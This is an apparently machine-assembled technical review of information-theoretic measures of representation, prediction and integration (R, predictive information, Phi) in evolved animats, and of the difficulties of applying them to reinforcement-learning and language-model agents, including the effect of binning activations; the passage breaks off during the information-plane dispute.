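# Measuring representation, predictive information and integration in deep reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

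## What do the animat measures count, and what did they show?

An animat is a small simulated creature that moves around a simple virtual world. Researchers evolve its controller, or brain, by scoring many random controllers on a task, copying the better ones with small mutations, and repeating this for thousands of generations. Since about 2010, a loose group of biologists, computer scientists and neuroscientists has measured how three properties of these brains change as they evolve: how much a brain represents of its world, how well its inputs predict what comes next, and how far it works as one unit rather than as separate parts. Each measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) and *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026)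 still cite the group's early studies.

The measures can be defined for anything that has inputs, internal states and a surrounding world, not just animats. That includes deep reinforcement-learning agents (neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards) and language models. It is much less clear whether anyone can compute the measures for those systems, or what the results would mean. It helps to know first what the measures mean in animats, which are small enough to check.

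Most of these animats have a Markov brain, which *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) describes as an evolvable network of binary neurons, or nodes, with logic gates between them. Each node is on (1) or off (0). At every time step, each gate reads the values of a few nodes and writes new values into a few others, so the brain's next state depends only on its present one. The brain can still have memory, because a gate can keep writing a node's value back into the same node. The world sets the sensor nodes, the motor nodes move the animat, and the rest are internal. A genome, a long list of integers, encodes which nodes each gate reads and writes to, and the gate's truth table.

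### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures the uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X once Y is known.

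Suppose a faulty wire carries a fair bit X, flips it one time in four, and outputs Y. Before anyone looks at Y, the uncertainty about X is 1 bit. Afterwards, there is a three-in-four chance that X equals Y, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is therefore about 0.19 bits. Now let Z record whether the wire flipped the bit. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the information Y gives about X when Z is already known. Here it is 1 bit, because anyone who knows Z can undo the error and recover X from Y. Conditioning can also lower the mutual information. If Z were an exact copy of X, Y would add nothing and I(X;Y|Z) would be zero.

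*The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) gives an example with real data from a transfer-RNA gene of the bacterium *E. coli*. The letter at position 28 determines the letter at position 42, because the two pair up when the molecule folds. Knowing the letter at position 28 removes only about 0.64 of the roughly 1.8 bits of uncertainty about position 41. Information in this sense is whatever lets an observer predict better than chance, whether or not the system itself uses it.

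### Representation, prediction and integration

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, wanted a number for how much an agent's internal states M carry about its environment E. Plain mutual information I(E;M) will not do, they argue, because a digital camera would score very well on it. The scene in front of the lens fully determines the camera's state, and the camera has learned nothing. They therefore condition on the current sensor state S:

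R = I(E;M|S) = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S)

The last term is the information that all three variables share. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". They also note that the three-way term can be negative. In the faulty wire example, it equals 0.19 − 1 = −0.81 bits. R is never negative, but it can exceed I(E;M) when the memory can be interpreted only together with the sensor readings.

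Suppose food lies to the left or to the right with equal probability. A sensor shows which side at time 1 and goes blank at time 2, and the agent has to move at time 3. At time 2, the blank sensor leaves one bit of uncertainty about where the food is. If the agent has stored the side in an internal node, reading that node removes all of the uncertainty, so R = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A purely reactive agent's internal states depend only on the current input, which is blank whichever side the food is on. Reading them removes no uncertainty, so R = 1 − 1 = 0.

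At time 1, however, R is zero for both agents, because the sensor already shows all the relevant information and even a perfect copy of it in the brain doesn't raise R. Pooling times 1 and 2, with "blank" treated as a separate sensor value, would give an R of half a bit for the agent that stored the food's location. R therefore depends on which moments one records as well as on the brain.

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a process. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that it vanishes under complete order, because there is no uncertainty to reduce, and under complete randomness, because the past doesn't help predict the future. Animat researchers usually measure it over a single time step, in two ways that Schossau and colleagues compare. The sensor-to-sensor version, I(S_t;S_{t+1}), is high when the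 agent's movements change its view in varied but predictable ways. The sensor-to-motor version, I(S_t;A_{t+1}), where A stands for the motors, is high when actions follow from what the sensors just detected.

In the food example, the agent that remembers moves to the correct side every time, but its sensor is blank just before the move, so its sensor-to-motor information at that step is zero. An agent that moved at random would also score zero, while one that moved toward the food in direct response to the signal at time 1 would score one bit. Low sensor-to-motor information can therefore occur both in an agent that relies wholly on memory and in one that is useless.

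The third measure, Φ (phi), comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, computed it as follows. Cut the network into parts. For each part alone, take the uncertainty about its present state that remains when one knows that part's state one step later, and add these up. Then subtract the same quantity for the whole network:

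EI = Σ H(part now | same part next) − H(whole now | whole next)

Effective information (EI) is the information lost by tracing the parts separately. Φ is the EI at the weakest cut, where the loss is smallest after adjusting for the size of the parts. Without this adjustment, the weakest cut would almost always separate a single node from the rest.

Suppose two nodes start with random values and swap them at every step. The pair's next state determines its present state exactly, but each node's next value gives no information about its own present value, so Φ = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If each node copies itself instead, its next value determines its own present value, and Φ = 0. The agent that keeps the food bit in a self-copying node therefore gains one bit of R but adds nothing to Φ.

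A network with one disconnected node always has Φ = 0, because the weakest cut separates that node from the rest. Edlund and colleagues therefore look for the group of nodes with the highest Φ, which they call the main complex. In their illustration, seven AND gates together have a Φ of 0.269 bits, while the main complex of five has 1.327 bits. Searching all the cuts becomes impractical at around two dozen nodes.

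### A maze with a disappearing signal

Edlund and colleagues put their animats in a maze of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. A beacon inside each door shows whether the next door lies to the right. The signal disappears as soon as the animat steps out, so, as in the food example, the bit becomes useful after it has vanished. The brain has 12 nodes (six sensors, two motors and four internal nodes) and probabilistic gates. The researchers ran evolution 64 separate times, each for 50,000 generations with a population of 300 genomes, and tested the evolved animats on ten new mazes.

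Around generation 15,000 of the most successful run, the animat began to hold the beacon's signal in one self-copying node until it reached the next wall. Its final score was 88% of the maximum, compared with 93% for a controller the researchers wrote by hand. By the end, the other three internal nodes contributed nothing to its fitness.

Across the 64 final brains, every measure rose with fitness. The rank correlation with fitness was 0.94 for the Φ of the main complex, 0.63 for sensor-to-motor predictive information, and 0.34 for the total information that the whole brain carried from one step to the next. Edlund and colleagues conclude that integration tracks competence better than prediction does once a task needs memory. This conclusion is reasonable, but two features of the experiment weaken it somewhat.

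The runs fell into two groups, above 70% and below about 60% of maximum fitness, depending almost entirely on whether the animat used the beacon. Any measure that distinguished the two groups would show a sizeable rank correlation with fitness, so much of the 0.94 correlation probably reflects whether the animat used one remembered bit. Edlund and colleagues also report that the main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and only occasionally the memory node. They computed Φ from the states they observed while the animat moved, so dependence that runs from the motors through the maze and back to the sensors can raise it. A high Φ may therefore describe this loop as much as anything inside the brain.

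They had also expected sensor-to-motor information to be a poor guide to fitness wherever memory mattered. It often was, but in some runs it was a very good guide, and they could not explain why.

### Catching small blocks and dodging large ones

Marstaller and colleagues used a task that requires memory. Blocks fall diagonally through a 20 × 20 grid that wraps around at the sides, and the animat on the bottom row has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. Its four sensors point upward with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings could come from a block of either size. The animat has to compare readings from at least two moments to tell which way a block is drifting.

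The brains have 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors and ten internal nodes. Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 populations of Markov brains with deterministic gates and another 200 of small artificial neural networks, all for 10,000 generations. To compute R, they chose four bits to describe the world: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and whether it is moving left or right.

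Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of brain, but it rose more in the Markov brains, which also did better at the task. Eighteen of the 200 Markov lineages reached a perfect score, while the best neural networks got 77 of 80 trials right. R was higher when the researchers compared the brain with the world two steps earlier instead of the present world, and it fell again at three steps. This fits the task, since an animat needs two steps to judge a block's direction and then has to act quickly.

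In the Markov brains, by contrast, sensor-to-motor predictive information rose at first and then declined as the animats improved, while the total entropy of the motors stayed about the same. The latest sensor reading therefore explained less and less of what the motors did, and more of it came from internal states. In the neural networks, predictive information rose slightly overall. It is therefore not a reliable general index of competence, because it fell while the better type of brain was still improving.

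The neural networks, which are closer to today's systems than Markov brains are, give another reason for caution about R. Among the 200 final Markov brains, fitter ones tended to have higher R, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier experiment on neural networks with fixed wiring, R had stayed roughly constant while fitness rose, so Marstaller and colleagues let evolution change the connections as well as their weights. They suspect that memories form less easily in networks built from weighted sums than in networks with arbitrary logic. The measurement may also have missed something, because the researchers thresholded the internal units' continuous values, which ranged from −1 to 1, at zero before computing R.

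### Tasks that need more memory

If integration helps with memory, harder memory tasks should produce more of it. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, using four versions of the block game and a smaller brain of eight nodes (two sensors, four internal nodes and two motors). They evolved 50 populations per task for 60,000 generations.

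Albantakis and colleagues used a later, more elaborate version of Φ, so their values can't be compared with those from the maze. Edlund and colleagues used the states that occurred while the animat moved, whereas Albantakis and colleagues worked out how the brain would respond from every possible state, weighting each equally. From this they identified "concepts", which are nodes or groups of nodes whose current state constrains the brain's past and future in a way that their separate parts do not. Φ then measures how much the set of concepts changes when noise replaces the signals running one way across a cut between nodes, using the cut that makes the least difference. A chain without feedback and a single node that copies itself both score zero. Sensors and motors can never belong to the main complex.

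| Task | Catch (block width) | Avoid (block width) | Mean final fitness | Correlation of fitness with number of concepts | Correlation of fitness with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In Task 1 the animat can identify a wide block from a single sensor reading, so it needs memory only for the block's direction. In Tasks 2 and 3 it also needs memory to sort the blocks, and in Task 4 it has to combine information from at least three moments. Albantakis and colleagues found more concepts and higher Φ in Task 4 than in Task 1, and the difference grew when they compared only lineages of similar fitness. The correlations were calculated within each of 50 lineages over its history, then averaged. The 0.94 from the maze was calculated across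 the final brains of separate runs, so it measures a different relationship.

The individual lineages are perhaps more informative than the averages. Of the 13 that solved Task 1 perfectly, seven had Φ = 0. One of these seven had been integrated for a while, and its fitness jumped when it lost that integration. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect lineages were integrated. No lineage reached a perfect score in Task 4, but all eight that scored above 90% had an integrated main complex. When the researchers disabled one of the two sensors in Task 1, so that the animat had to compensate with memory, the number of concepts and Φ rose to about their Task 4 levels.

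These results support a link between memory demand and integration, but only when nodes and time steps are limited. Albantakis and colleagues say that a modular brain with Φ = 0 could solve any of these tasks if it had enough of both. The animats had only four internal nodes, so they had to evolve to reuse them in combination. A network with millions of units does not face this constraint, so the link may well not carry over to large systems.

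Sensor-to-motor information also fell in this study, in Tasks 1 and 2, after an early peak. Albantakis and colleagues use the term "predictive information" only for the mutual information between the current state of the whole brain and its state one step later. This measure rose in every task and was highest in Task 4. Whether predictive information rose or fell therefore depends on which variables are used to calculate it.

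### What a high value is worth

Later animat work makes it harder to treat any of these numbers as a score for ability. *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information* (2019) reports on animats that learn during their lives. Each had to find out by trial and error which of four outputs turned it left, turned it right, moved it forward or did nothing. Of 200 evolutionary runs, 13 produced animats that clearly benefited from learning. In these, a variant of Φ that takes less computation fell over the generations and also within each lifetime (the abstract describes an increase, but the measured values fall). The paper's explanation is that random brains can have high Φ without being good at anything, whereas successful ones need at least some minimum. On this account, a Φ far above the minimum for a task is little evidence of ability.

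R can also fail to match performance. As Schossau and colleagues observe, an agent may represent an approaching threat and fail to respond to it, and another may do very well on sensor input alone. They also rewarded the measures directly, multiplying an animat's task score by a term that grew with one of them, in 128 runs of the block game for each measure. Rewarding R or the easier-to-compute variant of Φ helped evolution find good brains, while rewarding either kind of one-step predictive information hindered it. So R and integration do seem to capture something that a brain can use later, at least in a task built around memory, while one-step prediction favours reflexes.

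### Why the numbers could be exact

All of these results rest on unusually clean measurements, because an animat can be "perfectly introspected", as the 2019 paper puts it. Eight binary nodes have 256 joint states, 12 have 4,096 and 16 have 65,536, so a computer can list them all. Albantakis and colleagues tabulated where each of the 256 states of an eight-node animat leads.

The researchers also knew the true state of the world because they had programmed it. Marstaller and colleagues had 80 starting conditions (20 positions, two sizes and two directions) with 20 time steps each, or 1,600 situations. They could compress these into four bits and check afterwards that the bits captured what mattered, though they concede that their choice of bits reflects their own view of what is salient.

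They could also run every possible case, because the gates were deterministic and the brain started each trial in the same state. The observed frequencies across the 80 trials are therefore the true probabilities. Four world bits and 16 nodes allow about a million joint combinations, so 1,600 observations would be far too few if they were only a sample. In the maze study, the gates were probabilistic, so Edlund and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from 100 test runs of 1,000 steps for each brain.

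A deep network starts with none of these advantages. Its activations are continuous, so there is no list of states to go through. Thresholding every unit at zero, as Marstaller and colleagues did, would produce a list, but a layer of only 1,000 units would then have about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns, and any recording would contain only a tiny fraction of them. A game simulator may at least expose the full state of its world, but for a language model, nobody has defined a variable with known values for the world its text refers to. A researcher studying a deep network must also choose what counts as sensors, memory and world before computing anything, whereas the builder of an animat settles this by assigning each node a role.

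## What are the world, the sensors and the memory in a deep network agent?

Schossau and colleagues say R is simple to measure as long as the states of the sensors, the brain and the environment can be observed directly. The numbers inside a deep network are also easy to read, but assigning them to these roles is harder. How much harder depends on the kind of network.

### A recurrent policy

A policy is the part of an agent that turns observations into actions. A recurrent policy also carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next and updates it with each new observation. Many recurrent policies use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer whose learned gates control what the vector keeps and discards.

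Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, trained a deep network agent on a task that suits the animat measures well. The world repeats a pattern of three symbols (2, 1, 1), and the agent earns a reward for producing the current symbol. In some rounds it sees the symbols, and in others it sees only zeros and has to remember its place in the pattern. Its network has an input layer of 64 units, an LSTM of 32 units and an output layer that scores the two possible actions.

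Here the world E has six states (three positions in the pattern, each visible or hidden), the sensors S show a symbol or a zero, the memory M is the state of the LSTM, and each time step is one symbol. Suppose the LSTM tracks the position perfectly. In a hidden round, the zero leaves three equally likely positions, so R = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a visible round, a 2 identifies the position and a 1 leaves two candidates, so R averages two-thirds of a bit.

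The roles are not always this clear, even in reinforcement learning. Ingel and colleagues also studied a grid-world agent that had no memory vector, so they had to define an internal state for it themselves.

*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's read-only memory, which holds its fixed rules, from its adaptive memory, which it rewrites as it goes. R covers only the adaptive memory. Weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have no entropy if they stay constant during a test, so they share no information with anything. The LSTM agent's weights may store the pattern 2, 1, 1, but this adds nothing to R.

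Counting such knowledge requires letting the environment vary. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) does this and proves that an optimal policy contains n log m bits about its environment, where n is the number of environment states and m is the number of actions available in each. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. These bits are about which environment the agent is in, whereas R is about the current state of one environment.

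### A transformer that writes text

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which turn each token in the context (the text so far) into a vector, pass the vectors through a stack of layers, and output a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the context and runs the network again. GPT-2-small, an early example, has 12 layers, a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and a context of at most 1,024 tokens.

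When the model acts as an agent, some of its tokens call a tool, such as a search engine or a command line. The program running the model then pauses the writing, runs the tool and adds the output to the context. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) therefore counts time separately in layers, tokens and switches between writing and using a tool. Any of the three could serve as the time step for a measure of prediction or integration.

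Predictive information and integration both depend on the choice of clock. On the token clock, the token that the model writes is also the next token it reads, so sensor-to-sensor and sensor-to-motor predictive information are the same quantity. On the tool clock they differ, because the model's command and the tool's output are different texts. Within the network, signals travel only from lower layers to higher ones, and a chain without feedback has Φ = 0 in the version of Φ that Albantakis and colleagues used. The only feedback loop runs through the text, when a written token returns as input.

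Memory is harder to identify. Most programs that run transformers keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate vectors for earlier tokens so that the network doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this cache as the memory state and the newest token as the input, which makes a transformer look much like an LSTM. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes transformers as recurrent networks whose hidden state can grow without limit.

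Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything from the text at each step. The output was identical to the output with the cache when the program always picked the most probable token. Two programs can therefore behave identically even if one carries a large memory between steps and the other carries only the text.

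| | Recurrent policy with an LSTM | Transformer that writes text |
|---|---|---|
| World E | The simulator's state, or chosen features of it | The state of the computer or website it acts on; the hidden process behind its text; a chosen fact |
| Sensors S | The current observation | The newest token; the latest tool output or message; the whole context |
| Memory M | The LSTM's state | The key-value cache; the activations at the last token; notes and files |
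| Unit | One LSTM unit, or a group of them | A neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer |
| Time step | One step of the environment | One layer, one token or one tool call |

For instance, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads or experts as units and one generated token as the time step. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens, and experts are interchangeable sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token.

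### Why R is either zero or a property of the transcript

For a transformer, R depends above all on what counts as the sensors. Let C be the whole context, including everything the model has written. Since the weights are fixed, C determines every activation (the numbers that the network's units compute), so M = f(C). Picking tokens at random doesn't change this, because each chosen token joins C before the network runs again. If the sensors are the whole context, then

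R = I(E;M|C) = H(E|C) − H(E|C,M) = 0.

The two entropies are equal because C determines M, so M adds no information once C is known. R is therefore zero for every transformer and every choice of E, however much information the model contains.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) made a similar argument earlier about the language model BERT, whose vectors researchers were searching for information about grammar. Those vectors cannot contain more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. If the whole context counts as a transformer's sensors, its vectors likewise contain no information about the world that is not already in the sensors. The same is true of the memory of a digital camera, which Marstaller and colleagues wanted R to exclude.

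The argument also applies to LSTMs and to Markov brains with deterministic gates, because the full history of observations determines their state if they always start from the same one. But those systems receive only the current observation at each step, so it would be odd to call the whole history their sensors. A transformer has the whole history available as input at every step, so both choices are reasonable.

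A toy transcript shows how much they differ. A file is on one of four servers, named Berlin, Madrid, Paris and Rome, with equal probability. The agent asks a tool where the file is, and the tool replies that it is on the server named after the capital of Germany, Spain, France or Italy, depending on the file's location. The agent then runs a disk check, and the tool reports that the check is complete, in the same words in all four cases. The agent must then choose a server.

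If S is the whole context, it includes the clue, so no uncertainty about the server remains and R = 0 − 0 = 0. If S is only the latest tool output, all four servers are equally likely given S, so the uncertainty is two bits. The activations differ between the four transcripts, so reading them removes all of that uncertainty, and R = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the clue had only narrowed the choice to two servers, R would have been 1 − 1 = 0 for the whole context and 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the latest tool output.

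A network with random weights scores two bits, which is also the score that seems right for an agent that remembers the clue. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different contexts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, both before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two contexts with the same activations.

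So I(E;M|S) = I(E;C|S) when S is the latest output. R then measures how much information the transcript contains about the world, and the calculation does not include the network. A log file of every tool output would also score two bits, even though it contains no general knowledge, such as what the capital of Italy is.

The proof assumes exact real numbers and smooth activation functions. Rounding or binning the activations can give different transcripts the same recorded values even when their exact activations differ. In practice, a trained and an untrained network may therefore score differently, partly because of how coarse the measurement is. A more direct remedy is to count only usable information, which is what a stated class of predictors can extract.

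Limiting the sensors to the newest token makes the problem worse. Once the model has read the last word of a tool output, the output's earlier words count as memory. R then rises while the agent is still reading, before it has had to remember anything in the ordinary sense.

### Notes, files and trails

Agents that run for a long time often exceed their context window, and many write notes to read later. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) proposes a rule for deciding whether such stores belong to the agent's memory or to the outside world. It treats Wikipedia as part of the outside world, because other people can change it without warning, but treats an offline copy that only the agent may write to as internal memory. Likewise, it counts running code in the agent's own virtual environment as reasoning, but running it on an external machine as acting on the world.

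To see how this affects R, suppose the agent in the toy example writes "Rome" in a notes file and the program then clears the context. The agent runs another disk check, which returns the usual uninformative report. It then opens its notes and runs one more disk check. E is still the server that holds the file.

| Moment | Notes are memory; S is the latest outside output | Notes are memory; S is the whole context | Notes are world; S is the latest output | Notes are world; S is the whole context |
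|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context cleared, notes unread | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Agent opens its notes | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One disk check later | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 0 |

The second column shows an exception to the zero result. While the notes are unread, the current context does not determine them, so they can hold information that the context lacks. Under the rule about control, giving a colleague permission to edit the notes file moves the notes from memory to world and removes two bits of representation, although nothing in the network or the file has changed. The rule may be sensible for designing agents, and its proposers say that practitioners may choose any consistent and useful framing. It is awkward for measurement, because the result can change when only a file permission does.

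Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) treat this more formally in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page corner knows that the page was once unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can drop at least one observation from it and predict the next observation equally well.

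They then tested whether artifacts let an agent manage with a smaller network. Agents had to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid while seeing only a small patch around themselves. Each condition used 30 random initialisations. A linear agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action that could not. In another experiment, the path was a gradually fading trail left by the agent itself. The trail helped significantly at one network size (256 weights per action), even though the agent received no reward for leaving it.

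The fading trail is the more relevant result because the researchers drew the fixed path themselves, which makes it closer to a signpost than to a memory. Some agents also gained from plain landmarks. The agents benefited by needing fewer weights, which R does not count. All of them chose their actions from the current observation alone, so their activations are a function of S. R is therefore zero by the same argument as before, even for an agent that navigates by its own trail. One would have to count the maze floor as part of M to credit that agent with a memory.

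### The world in an open-ended task

The builders of the block game could list every state of its world, but nobody has such a list for an agent that repairs software or searches the web. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to write into a single prompt, and a list of all its possible states would be larger still.

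The agent's observations can't replace the state either. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a computer's state without producing any informative output. Some tasks also barely have a separate state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which covers seven kinds of environment, distinguishes terminals and operating systems, which maintain their own state, from web search, where the conversation history carries the state. If E is the conversation history and the sensors are the latest output, R measures only the length and variety of the earlier text.

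One solution is to treat two histories as the same state of the world if they lead to the same predictions about what comes next, which avoids having to list the states in advance. But *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) finds that these states depend on what one wants to predict. A model of how the environment would respond to any actions can differ from a model of the events that the environment and one particular agent produce together. In one of the paper's examples, the first model needs infinitely many states and the second only finitely many. A researcher would therefore have to decide whether E covers everything the agent could encounter or only what it does encounter.

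Another way is to generate the text from a process with known hidden states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) did this with a small artificial process. An ideal observer of such a process would assign a probability to each hidden state and update it with every token. A linear projection of the trained network's final-layer activations recovered these probabilities. If the whole context counts as the sensors, R would be zero here too, because the text determines the ideal observer's probabilities. The finding is still informative because it shows how the network encodes the information, which R does not measure.

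For ordinary tasks, the most practical choice of world is probably a single fact that the experimenter can set at random and check, such as which server holds the file. Marstaller and colleagues similarly computed R separately for each of the four bits that described their world, and even for single nodes. The fact has to vary between runs, because a constant has no entropy and therefore no measurable representation. The result covers only that fact, and a low R could mean that the agent represents the situation in terms the experimenter didn't think of.

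### Choices that theory does not settle

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, discuss the same problem for synergy, the information that several parts of a system carry only when read together. They favour measuring synergy in AI systems, but stress that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the formula for information that the parts share. Any claim about synergy therefore holds only relative to these choices. In a language model, for example, a part could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer.

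They advise researchers to fix the choices on theoretical grounds, give a reason for each, and report at least one alternative. For the parts, this means repeating the analysis at another level of detail. For the timescale, it means stating the time lag as a number and showing the results at other lags. They accept that researchers will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the list, and object only when a departure isn't reported.

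The advice also applies to R, with the boundary between memory and world as one more choice to declare. But robustness tests are most useful when the alternatives are different ways of measuring the same thing, as heads and experts may be. The whole context and the latest tool output define different quantities. For the same transcript, the first gives zero bits, which is what the network holds beyond its entire input, and the second gives two bits, which is what it holds beyond the most recent piece. Both values are correct.

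## How does cutting activations into bins change the result?

Computing an animat measure for a deep network usually requires discretizing its activations, which means dividing each unit's range into a few intervals, or bins, and recording only which bin each value falls in. Marstaller and colleagues did this in the simplest way, by thresholding their neural networks' units at zero. The choice of bins often determines most of the result, because the measure's exact value, without binning, is typically infinite or constant.

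### Why the exact value is rarely informative

Suppose a unit receives a real number X and outputs h = tanh(0.5X). The tanh function maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and never gives two inputs the same output, so X can be recovered from h to any number of decimal places. Each decimal place adds about 3.3 bits, so the mutual information I(X;h) is infinite. It would also be infinite if the weight were 0.6, so training can change the weight without changing the information.

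Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that this holds for whole networks. If the inputs vary continuously and the units use tanh or a similar function, the information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem doesn't cover ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged but output zero for all negative ones, and so can erase information.

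Using a finite set of test inputs removes the infinity but does not help much. As Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, most networks give every input in a dataset its own pattern of activations, so the information is the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits before and after training.

To get a number that depends on the network, a researcher has to add noise to the activations or cut them into bins, and the noise level or number of bins then sets the scale of the result. Suppose a unit copies an input drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the researcher adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²), which is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01. Similarly, the maximum per unit is 4.9 bits with 30 bins and 8.2 bits with 300.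 *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives the same warning.

One defence of binning is that the infinity is unphysical. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) set continuous entropy aside in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* because no physical detector can distinguish infinitely many states. This is a good reason to use some finite resolution, but it doesn't determine which one.

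Without bins, the predictive information between a network's whole state at one step and its state at the next can be infinite, because both states are continuous. R cannot be infinite if the world variable E has only a few values, because it cannot exceed the uncertainty about E that remains once the sensor values are known. But without bins even an untrained network reaches that limit, as in the four-server example, so any lower value of R is partly a result of the bins.

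### Where the cuts fall

The three most common schemes place the cuts differently. Equal-width bins divide the range into intervals of the same size. A median split puts half of a unit's recorded values in each of two bins. K-means clustering looks for k centres as close as possible to the values and assigns each value to its nearest centre.

A unit might sit near −1 on 95% of time steps and near +1 on the other 5%. If each cluster gets its own bin, the unit's entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits. A median split gives 1 bit, as it does for any unit whose values are all different. The cut falls among the values near −1, so it may put −0.998 and −0.997 in different bins.

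Now suppose the unit is near +1 exactly when some event occurs, such as an obstacle coming into view. The event has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the unit carries all of that information before it is binned. After a median split, all the events fall in the upper bin, but they make up only a tenth of it. The remaining uncertainty about the event is about 0.23 bits, so the split unit carries only 0.05 bits about it.

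| Scheme | Entropy of the unit | Information about the event |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal-width bins, cut at zero | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| K-means, k = 2 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Median split | 1 bit | 0.05 bits |
| Thirty equal-width bins, with an edge through the middle of the values near −1 | 1.24 bits | 0.29 bits |

The median split thus overstates how much the unit varies and understates how much it represents. It can also distort predictive information. If the tiny variations near −1 drift slowly, the unit tends to stay in the same half from one step to the next, and the measured predictive information is nearly one bit, mostly about the drift.

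Hintze and Adami, who had both worked on the animat studies, abandoned the median split for a similar reason in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They wanted to find which hidden units pass information from a network's input to its output. Their network had 20 hidden tanh units and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images of the standard MNIST dataset. They had previously split each unit's activations at the median, which forces the unit's entropy to the maximum. They found the assumption of maximum entropy inappropriate for most neurons and switched to k-means with k = 2.

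K-means is the better choice for a unit with two distinct levels, but no scheme suits every unit. If a unit's activation is 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, a cut at zero loses the whole bit, while k-means and a median split both recover it. If a unit has four meaningful levels, any two-bin scheme loses some of the information. K-means with k = 2 splits even a unit that varies by only a millionth into two clusters, so it can give a practically constant unit up to one bit of entropy.

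### The information-plane dispute

The best evidence on how much bins matter comes from an argument about image and pattern classifiers. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer T had about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct label, I(T;Y), during training. They called the plot of one against the other the information plane.

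Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units and learned to sort all 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits into two classes. They cut each unit's range into 30 equal bins and repeated the training 50 times from different random weights. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, for most of the remaining training, they appeared to lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the loss "compression" and believed that it largely explained why deep networks do well on examples they haven't seen.

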